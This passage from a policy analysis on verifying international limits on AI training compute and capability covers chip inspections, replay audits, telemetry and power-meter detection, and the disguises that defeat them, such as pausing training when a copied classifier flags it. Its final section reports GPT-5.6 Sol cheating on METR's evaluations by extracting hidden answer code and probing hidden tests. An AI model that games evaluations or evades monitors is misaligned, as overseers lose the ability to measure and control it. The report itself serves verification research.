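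For GPT-3 and 1,000 chips, the table gives 243 inspections a year, but the formula gives 229 (own arithmetic). The run takes 3,634 chip-days, or 121 chips for 30 days, which is 12.1% of the stock. Multiplying this by 95% gives a detection rate of 0.115 per inspection, so the number of inspections needed is ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.115), or 18.8 a month. The table's figure comes from replacing −ln(1 − 0.115) with 0.115, a common simplification that is accurate when the run occupies a small fraction of the chips. The simplification always overstates the number of inspections, and the error is large when the fraction is large. For PaLM and 1,000 chips, the table gives 29 inspections a year and the formula gives about 10 (own arithmetic).

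### What has to be true

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H operations can't show a violation, since the developer could lawfully have stopped there, and a run that goes slightly over the limit leaves almost no time to take an incriminating snapshot. H and T in the formula therefore describe the second half of a run that reaches twice the limit, so a calculation for 30 days applies to a violation that takes 60 days in all on the same chips. Shavit thinks that missing a smaller excess may do limited harm because models improve slowly with added computation. A verifier that disagrees and wants to be sure of catching runs of 10^26 FLOP would have to forbid everything above 5 × 10^25, which would roughly double the inspections (own arithmetic).

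Random sampling also requires a complete register of chips, because an inspector cannot draw a chip that is missing from the list. Shavit proposes building the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Each chip would have an identity burned into it, and its owner would be responsible for it until it was resold or destroyed. The same inspections would test the register, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not produce it. The burned-in identity would also prevent an owner from moving a chip between two sites so that inspectors count it twice, a trick the IAEA has to guard against when it inspects states' nuclear material.

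The firmware is still a proposal. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features that the firmware requires, and some may be impossible to upgrade. There was also no reliable way for firmware to tell neural network training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until there is one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that their owners submit to monitoring.

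The stock C has to include the chips of everyone who might contribute to the run. If a government makes ten companies each lend a tenth of the chips, the detection rate from auditing one company is ten times lower than if that company had done the whole run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, with the whole world's chips as the stock. This requires many more inspections, and he considers it feasible only for the largest runs.

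### Why stretching or spreading the run does not help

A violator barely lowers the chance of detection by using fewer chips for longer. With a tenth of the chips, each round of inspection is less likely to sample one of them, but the run takes ten times as long and faces ten times as many rounds. Shavit calculated the detection probability for runs stretched up to a hundredfold that originally used up to 20% of the owner's chips, and found that it never fell by as much as 5%.

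At the 20% end of that range, a verifier that planned for 90% detection would still get 87.3% against a run stretched a hundredfold (own arithmetic). The violator's chance of escape would rise by more than a quarter, from 10% to 12.7%, but a one-month run would then take more than eight years. When the run occupies a small part of the stock, the violator gains almost nothing by stretching it. A verifier can also remove the gain by using the simplified calculation behind Shavit's table, which requires slightly more inspections but keeps detection at 90% however long the run lasts (own arithmetic).

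Using more chips for less time exploits a different weakness, the low frequency of snapshots. If each chip takes part for only three days, most will not take a snapshot in that time. But the total number of snapshots stays the same, because it depends on total chip time. Spreading the run also leaves snapshots on more chips, because fewer of them are duplicates from the same chip.

A training run the size of GPT-3 produces about 363 snapshots on average. If the run uses 121 chips for 30 days, about 115 of them will hold at least one snapshot. If it uses 1,211 chips for three days, about 314 will, so a random inspection is almost three times as likely to find such a chip (own arithmetic). Shavit proves more generally that, for a given snapshot frequency and maximum run length, using more chips never lowers the chance of detection.

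Both results assume that snapshots occur at random and that the violator cannot predict which chips the verifier will draw. They also compare runs of the same total size. A violator can still lower its chance of being caught by training a smaller model, which needs less chip time and leaves fewer snapshots.

### The calculation with the chips of 2026

The world now has many more AI chips than in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, citing Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing. The table applies Shavit's formula to a single worldwide stock of that size, using his values for chip speed, snapshots and run length (own arithmetic). The last column uses his guess that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

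| Training limit H (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | Chips inspected per month, 90% detection | Chips inspected per month, 95% detection | Inspectors for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 386 | 127,000 | 165,000 | 1,540 |
| 10^25 | 3,860 | 12,690 | 16,510 | 154 |
| 10^26 | 38,600 | 1,270 | 1,650 | 15 |
| 10^27 | 386,000 | 126 | 164 | 2 |

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, inspecting about 1,270 chips a month would give a 90% chance of catching a violator, and inspecting 1,650 would give a 95% chance. That is less than one chip in 10,000. Under the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need a hundred times as many inspections.

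A single developer is much easier to check than the whole world. If inspectors sampled only from one company's 183,000 H100s, each inspection would have a detection rate of 0.2 against a run of this size, and the 14 checks in the running example would be enough for a month (own arithmetic).

Shavit also estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide with 90% probability would take 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. The table gives 154 inspectors for the same limit, although it assumes twice as many chips. Shavit was looking several years ahead and assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A violator needs fewer chips if they are faster, so the number of inspections depends on the total computing power of the stock. His stock was equivalent to 30 million H100s, compared with 20.2 million in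 the table.

The true figure for late 2026 is probably higher than either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to 8 January. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

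If the total grew at the same rate as quarterly sales, it would have reached roughly 35 million H100-equivalents by the start of December. A limit of 10^26 would then require about 2,200 inspections a month for 90% detection and 2,860 for 95%. For a limit of 10^25, the verifier would need about 267 inspectors for 90% detection, more than in Shavit's estimate (own arithmetic). If growth continues at this rate and the limit stays the same, the number of inspectors needed will also rise about 2.5-fold every year.

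These totals are uncertain. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and it does not cover the smaller manufacturers or deduct retired chips. If the total is off by some percentage, the number of inspections needed is off by about the same percentage.

How fast a violator can run the chips matters just as much. Shavit assumes every chip runs at its full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, about 10^15 operations a second. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so a violator would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 510 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of detecting a 10^26 run among 20.2 million chips. But Epoch AI notes that the major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which chips usually process about twice as fast. At 40% of that speed, a chip performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, so Shavit's assumption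 would still be slightly cautious (own arithmetic).

The estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is much less well supported. It works out to about four or five chips each working day (own arithmetic), and Shavit offers no trial to support it. He recommends practice inspections in data centres partly to find out what inspections would cost. Inspectors are only part of the expense, since owners would also have to store the records of every run that touched a sampled chip, including small and lawful runs, and the verifier would have to test those records.

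The incomplete register is a more serious problem than the number of inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and had located 15% in identified facilities. A 30-day run at the 10^26 limit occupies about 38,600 H100s, or 0.2% of the stock (own arithmetic), so a register that is 99.8% complete could still miss every chip the run uses.

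## How reliably one check exposes a forbidden training run

A check on computation can miss a violation in two ways. The verifier may examine a piece of work that has nothing to do with the violation, or it may examine the right piece and fail to recognise it. Let v be the share of the pieces open to examination that belong to the violation, and r the chance of recognising such a piece. The detection rate per check is then

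d = v × r

The running example's rate of 0.2 can arise from very different checks. In one, a fifth of a developer's job records are false, and the verifier recognises every false record it examines. In another, the verifier reads a power meter that covers the whole building, so v is 1, but recognises disguised training only one time in five. A better instrument would raise d only in the second case, because d in the first is already at its limit of 0.2.

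The size of the run and the number of chips or records to draw from determine v, as in Shavit's formula. Only experiments can show what r is.

### Replaying part of a training run

In a replay, the verifier repeats part of a training run to see whether the developer's record is true. The idea goes back to proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe it in *REPLAYAUDIT*, the developer saves intermediate states of the model, and the verifier recomputes stretches of training between them, prioritizing those where the weights changed most. Shavit's chip snapshots depend on this kind of test.

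A current version works like this:

1. Before training, the developer and the verifier agree on the starting model, the data and the settings.
2. During training, the developer computes a hash of the record of every step and saves a checkpoint every few steps. The checkpoint has to contain the complete state of the run, including the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Otherwise a rerun would take a different path.
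3. At the end, the developer hands over the hashes. This seals the record, since an altered record would no longer match its hash.
4. Only then does the verifier draw steps at random.
5. For each drawn step, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training up to that step and compares the result with the record.

The comparison is difficult because chips round the result of every operation, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so two honest runs of the same step can differ in the last digits. Proof-of-learning therefore accepted any result within a numerical margin. The verifier flags honest developers if the margin is too narrow, and a cheat can exploit it if it is too wide. Xia and colleagues cite *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (Fang et al., 2023) for the danger that a developer adds up many small changes to the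 model, each within the margin.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* is more optimistic. It argues that any meaningful tampering with the model changes the result by several orders of magnitude more than rounding does. Its scheme doesn't need this margin to catch most other kinds of cheating, because an invented block fails the hash comparison. The argument is probably right for a developer who invents whole stretches of a run, but it is less reliable for one who does most of the work. In the SciCheck experiments, one forger passed after computing 35 of the 50 steps in a segment.

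### ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit, a system by Xia and colleagues, allows no margin. The chips run in a mode that always rounds the same way, and a rerun must match the record to the last bit. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched. The reproducible mode and the record-keeping slowed training by 13% to 50% for models with 7 billion parameters. The verifier also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

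For the main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) for 100 steps and planted three violations. They reported a false loss (the model's measured error) at step 19, reported a false size for the weight update at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps. It accepted the first seven it checked and rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the rerun produced about 0.085. They then had the verifier check steps 19 and 51, and it rejected both.

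With a smaller model, the verifier rejected the tampered runs in all nine audits and accepted an honest run in all 29 audits. By the rule of three, 29 audits without a false alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% (own arithmetic). The true uncertainty is larger, because all 29 audits covered the same run.

For the tampering they tried, r is therefore close to 1, so success depends mostly on whether a false record is drawn. The table shows the chance that 10 draws from 200 records include a false one. The first three chances are from Xia and colleagues, and the rest are this report's calculations.

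| False records among 200 | Chance that 10 draws include one | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
| 5 | 23% | 90 |
| 10 | 41% | 51 |
| 24 | 73% | 23 |

A single false record mainly matters to a client who fears one hidden manipulation, such as a planted backdoor. A developer hiding a forbidden training run needs many false records, because the run occupies chips for weeks and the records have to account for that time. A run the size of GPT-3 would occupy 12% of a 1,000-chip data centre for a month, so if 200 records covered equal amounts of that month's chip time, 24 would be false.

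The chance of detection is often higher than the table's figures, because the verifier also reruns the steps between the checkpoint and the drawn step. With five skipped updates among 200 steps and a checkpoint every five steps, rerunning these extra steps raises the chance of finding a skipped update from 23% to 55%.

Xia and colleagues also tried targeted draws, taking 80% of them from the 15% of steps whose reported loss and update size looked most unusual. When the developer had quadrupled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, at five of 200 steps, 19 targeted draws gave a 90% chance of hitting at least one of the five. Random sampling needed 74. Targeting worked badly for skipped updates. Across three runs, only one of the 15 skipped updates was in the top 15%, and in two of the runs targeted sampling needed 92 draws for the same chance. The developer also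 writes the reports that determine the ranking and could smooth them, so a verifier should not base its estimate of d on targeted draws.

The experiments differ greatly from a frontier training run. They all used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Replay was also not especially fast. The verifier took 145 seconds to check a run that had taken 363 seconds to train, although it reran only 34 steps. The auditor also has to see the model, the checkpoints and the training data, which is a serious disclosure if the auditor works for a rival state.

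The main weakness of audits for verifying a training limit is that a successful audit doesn't establish how much computation the developer used in total. A developer could submit a truthful record of a lawful run and train the forbidden model on other chips, so the verifier also has to find out what the rest of the chips were used for.

### Telling training from inference

The most obvious way to hide a forbidden training run is to disguise it as inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The size of a job does not reliably distinguish the two because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, a state can break a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. Traffic between chips in the same server may not help much either, because both training and inference benefit from spreading work across chips. Researchers have had more success with the physical effects of training,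 such as the brief dip in power when a chip updates a model's weights.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They collected the readings once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

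They then attacked the classifier in five rounds with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average for disguises it had not encountered before. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which was the easiest kind to detect. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and could pause training whenever the copy flagged its activity as suspicious. Up to 94% of this training escaped detection. After the researchers retrained the classifier on some of these attacks, it caught 43% to 87% of the others.

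A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise notes that an adversary who doesn't mind getting caught can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes, but one who wants to stay hidden and doesn't know the test would risk exposure with every attempt.

Rahman and Tajdari used readings collected by software that the operator controls, so their results hold only if the hardware prevents tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem by using a current probe that the verifier owns. They clamped the probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, and their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

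Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises that the classifier had not been trained on. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, which hides short LoRA updates in a long stream of inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule to cause no false alarms in the recordings they used for tuning, but it caused some in recordings they had held back.

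The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A slower run takes more chip time, so a verifier who samples chips at random moments is more likely to come across it. A disguise therefore lowers r but raises v. When LoRA training is hidden in inference, the largest slowdown would make the run take 3.3 times as much chip time, and d would rise by more than half even if r fell from 1 to 0.48. With the smallest slowdown for this disguise, 34%, the same fall in r would lower d by about a quarter (own arithmetic).

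In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, which would take much less hardware than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. The cycle's timing drifts, so the detector tracks it with a method from sonar. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second.

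Of the eight simulated disguises, only one worked well, and only in an extreme form. It varied the amount of work between exchanges until the rhythm was hard to follow. The best version hid the training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the verifier still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93%.

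A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter on the battery, since its charging would follow the same rhythm, but they did not simulate this case. They plan to test the method on real training across many chips, but do not yet have the hardware and experimental setup.

Measuring total energy use is much less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on hidden work. It can tighten this bound about twentyfold, but only with further assumptions about that work, such as its number format, which a power meter does not reveal.

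| Check | Test conditions | Detection | Detection with the hardest disguise | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.9% | 43–87% | 3.06% |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One chip | 97% accuracy over three classes | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | Not separate from the accuracy |
| Building power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96% in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day | 1% per five minutes, 0.1% per run |

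The percentages in the first two rows describe r, and the verifier still has to pick a chip that is taking part in the forbidden run. If 121 of a data centre's 1,000 chips take part, a verifier who recognises training 98.9% of the time has to examine 24 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the run. If a disguise lowers recognition to 43%, the verifier has to examine 57 chips (own arithmetic). This assumes that the disguise works or fails independently on each chip.

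### Recomputed inference and network taps

If a developer declares that its chips were serving users, the verifier can run some of the same requests through the declared model and compare the answers. A disagreement could mean that the developer used a model that needs less computation, which would leave computing time for something else. *DiFR* (2025) measures how far each token, or piece of a word, departs from what the declared model would have produced. It reports a summary score for how well this measure separates honest from incorrect inference when the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, but a verifier cannot use that score as d.

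*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tests a similar method against an adversary who smuggles a model's weights out inside its answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the adversary could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information, so stealing a typical large model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. Because the test covers weight theft, it doesn't show how often recomputation would expose a hidden training run.

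Network taps could monitor all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would copy this traffic and store a timestamped hash of it. The developer would later have to show that the declared work produces the same traffic. Even if the traffic matched perfectly, a separate check would be needed to show that the declared work is lawful.

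The gateway is a schematic design, and there appears to be no published measurement of a tap's detection rate, with or without an adversary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analyzing tapped traffic as an unsolved problem. It predicts that states could get around both taps and on-chip security features until research has made substantial progress. Anyone drafting a treaty that relied on taps today would have to guess d.

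### The threshold for raising an alarm

Many checks produce a score, and the verifier has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more honest work.

Suppose that the scores of honest and forbidden work follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity of the check, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area to its left. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold must lie z(1 − α) above the honest peak. For a detection rate of d, the forbidden peak must lie z(d) above the threshold. The distance between the peaks is the sum of the two:

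d′ = z(1 − α) + z(d)

This assumes that every examined piece belongs to the violation. If only a share v of the pieces does, r replaces d, and lowering the threshold can raise r but not v.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) applies the formula to people who check work without their usual software. In one example, reviewers find 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 78.9% at a rate of 20%. Their skill is the same in both cases, but they object more readily in the second.

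In the running example, a detection rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 1% give a d′ of about 1.48. The table shows how moving the verifier's threshold changes the results (own arithmetic).

| False-alarm rate per check | Detection rate per check | Checks needed for β = 5% | Chance of a false alarm in those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 54 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 14 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 6 | 26% |
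| 20% | 0.74 | 3 | 49% |

Running many checks with a high threshold for raising an alarm works best when the checks are automatic and take few resources. A verifier allowed only three visits needs a low threshold, which means about half of all honest developers will trigger an alarm.

False alarms accumulate in the same way as detections. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

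1 − (1 − α)^n

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 63%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per check. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, examining 24 chips in an honest data centre would produce at least one false alarm 53% of the time (own arithmetic).

Continuous monitoring makes the false-alarm problem worse. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a power meter with a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would flag an honest data centre on 94% of days if one suspicious recording were enough (own arithmetic). Kimpson and colleagues combine the recordings instead. For each one, they calculate p, the share of honest recordings that score at least as high, and assign a weight of 1/(2√p). A recording with a p of 1% gets a weight of 5, and an average one gets 0.7. They multiply the weights as the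 recordings come in and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

Five recordings in a row with a weight of 5 are enough to reach 1,000 (own arithmetic). An honest data centre has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000 if its recordings are independent. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms. The lower false-alarm rate makes detection slower, and the method flagged only 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour.

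### Following up an alarm

A verifier can avoid many false accusations by following up a first alarm with a closer check. Suppose a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates selects work for replay, and the replay catches 90% of false records and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones. If the two checks make errors independently, the false-alarm rate falls from 3.06% to 0.03%, while the detection rate falls only from 99% to 89% (own arithmetic). This also saves effort, because the verifier replays only the work the classifier flags.

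A verifier might first repeat the measurement, then ask for the job record, then replay part of the work and finally send inspectors. Each further step usually exposes more of the developer's secrets, so an honest developer may not want to go that far. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a wrongly flagged developer could construct a small, harmless job that triggers the same alarm. This would show that the classifier can make such a mistake, but not that it did so in this case, and a violator could build the same example.

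The parties therefore need to agree on what happens if a developer refuses the next step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and suggests that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a violator could stop the follow-up just before the replay.

### Malfunction or cheating

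Even a confirmed mismatch may have an innocent cause. A hardware fault can change a result, and a software update can change how chips round, which is enough to fail a check that requires results to match to the last bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* acknowledges that its method will flag bugs as well as theft.

Power meters can also mistake other activity for training, because they detect a rhythm in power use and not training itself. Kimpson and colleagues found a slow oscillation in one Nvidia chip that comes from its own power management. Processing a large batch of requests at once may also look like training. A verifier could keep a list of each site's harmless rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

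Repeating a replay reveals faults in the verifier's own equipment. It does not help if the fault occurred during the original run, because every correct replay will then disagree with the record. One wrong step looks the same whether a chip failed or the developer tampered with the step, and the steps after it may all be correct. The number of mismatches better distinguishes the two, since hiding a large run requires many false records.

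Suppose faults spoil one record in 1,000, and the verifier replays 1,000 records. If the verifier treats any mismatch as a violation, it accuses 63% of honest developers. Requiring at least five mismatches reduces that to 0.4%, but it also reduces the chance of catching a developer who has falsified another two records in every 1,000 from 95% to 18% (own arithmetic).

In a data centre with 1,000 chips, falsifying 0.2% of the records hides the work of two chips, which a verifier can safely ignore. Across the world's 20.2 million chips, falsifying the same share would hide enough computing for a 30-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. A verifier that tolerates this share of false records at every site, to allow for malfunctions, could therefore miss a forbidden run.

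## How reliably a test shows that a capability limit is exceeded

The amount of computation used to train a model is fixed once training ends. The model's capability is harder to measure because test scores depend partly on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out its abilities. Testers write the instructions, choose the tools and decide how long the model may work, and a model that fails a task with poor tools may solve it with better ones. Solving a task without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, while verifying that it is within a capability limit requires an upper bound.

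Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured the neutrons coming from warheads to distinguish the SS-20, a banned missile, from the SS-25, a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that arms control relies on physical measurements that independent experts can validate, and that AI has no equivalent. This is truer of capability than of computation, since inspectors can at least measure the power that a training run draws.

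Let q be the chance that the testers elicit a forbidden capability that the model has, and t the chance that the test then flags it. The detection rate per check is

d = q × t

If q is 0.25 and t is 0.8, d is 0.2, as in the running example. A longer test could raise t to nearly 1, but d would rise only to about 0.25, and the verifier would still need 11 checks. Doubling q instead raises d to 0.4 and cuts the number of checks from 14 to 6 (own arithmetic).

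Each check has to include a fresh attempt at elicitation. If one team sets the model up once and then runs 14 tests on it, the overall detection probability cannot exceed q, which is 25% here.

### How testers prepare a model

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

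METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tests a model. The testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate so that they can't tune the scaffold to the tasks that count. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

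Each of these steps can fail and leave the score too low. METR gives no figure for how much its tuning raises a score, so q remains unknown even for the best-known measurements of this kind. A model can also score low by underperforming on purpose. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, partly based on an AI review of the model's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

### How many tasks a limit on the success rate needs

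Suppose a rule forbids any model that solves more than 20% of a certain kind of task. Even with perfect elicitation, a model with a true success rate of 20% and a model with a true rate of 30% will both sometimes solve 25% of the tasks in a test. The verifier has to choose how large an excess the test must be able to detect.

Let p0 be the permitted success rate and p1 the rate that the verifier wants to catch. In a test with n tasks, the measured rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep both errors to 5%, the threshold for a breach must lie 1.645 standard deviations above p0 and 1.645 below p1. The gap between the two rates must therefore equal the sum of these distances, which gives

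n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p0(1 − p0)) + √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]^2

For a permitted rate of 20%, the results are as follows (own arithmetic).

| True success rate to be caught | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 751 |
| 30% | 200 |
| 40% | 54 |
| 50% | 25 |

With 200 tasks, the verifier would declare a breach if the model solved 50 or more. Reducing both error rates to 1% would double the number of tasks needed. A model with a true success rate between 20% and 30% breaks the rule, but its chance of passing is higher than the 5% allowed for a model at 30%. Shavit's chip inspections leave a similar gap, since they guarantee detection only for training runs of at least twice the limit.

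A verifier short of tasks can stop as soon as the result is clear. It starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.5 after each success (0.3/0.2) and by 0.875 after each failure (0.7/0.8). It declares a breach if the product reaches 19 and clears the model if the product falls to 1/19. The chances of declaring a false breach and of missing a real one both stay at about 5%, and testing a model whose true success rate is 20% or 30% takes only about 100 tasks on average (own arithmetic). The developer also sees fewer of the verifier's tasks.

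Running the same tasks again helps much less than adding new ones. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed ones half of the time, running each task six times gives as much information as running 1.4 times as many tasks once each, and further repeats can't raise this above 1.5 times. At six runs per task, the verifier would still need about 145 tasks to tell a 20% success rate from 30% (own arithmetic). Repeats would help more if the rule named a fixed list of tasks, but a model could then exceed the limit on similar tasks that are not on the list.

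Some capabilities may be dangerous even if the model rarely succeeds. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Very high success rates are hard to measure too. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

All these numbers hold only if the testers bring out everything the model can do. The test weakens quickly when they bring out only part of it. Suppose a model could solve 30% of the tasks but solves fewer with the testers' set-up. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 50 solved tasks, the chance of flagging the model changes as follows (own arithmetic).

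| Success rate that the testers elicit | Chance that the test flags the model |
|---|---|
| 30% | 95% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 22% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

Adding tasks would make the last two results worse, because a larger sample would show more precisely that the elicited rate is close to the permitted one.

### When only a few tasks are long enough

Testing a limit on advanced capability requires hard tasks, and it is expensive to write them and measure how long people take to complete them. METR's suite had 228 tasks in 2026, but only five took a human 16 hours or longer. A verifier that had to judge a model on these five tasks, with one run each, would face the following choice (own arithmetic).

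| Successes that count as a breach | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 50% | Chance of flagging a compliant model with a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 19% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 6% |

None of these thresholds keeps both error rates near 5%. Keeping both that low would take about 25 tasks. If the verifier counts a single success as a breach, it will accuse two out of three developers whose models succeed at exactly the permitted rate.

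METR fits a curve to the results on all tasks, relating the chance of success to the time a human needs, and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. Shorter tasks therefore help determine the result, but a long horizon depends on the assumption that difficulty keeps growing with length in the same way. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

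The uncertainty is wide even for horizons well below 16 hours. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a treaty had capped the horizon at four hours, the estimate would have been under the cap, but the top of the range would have been well over it.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit of ten minutes would be a poor choice because a slight improvement could take a model from well below the limit to well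 above it.

Errors in the human completion times also make the measured horizons less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then correspond to anything from 7 to 37 hours (own arithmetic). Taking account of humans who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't help a verifier decide whether a particular model exceeds a limit. A limit on the success rate for an agreed kind of task would avoid having to convert results into human hours.

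### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

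The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under a hypothetical limit of 16 hours, Sol would comply according to the first estimate and exceed the limit according to the other two. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the result also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the whole interval lies below 16 hours, Sol fails even under METR's usual rule. If the verifier has to show that it lies above 16 hours, Sol passes even when METR discards the cheating. A treaty would have to specify both the scoring rule and the burden of proof before anyone runs a test.

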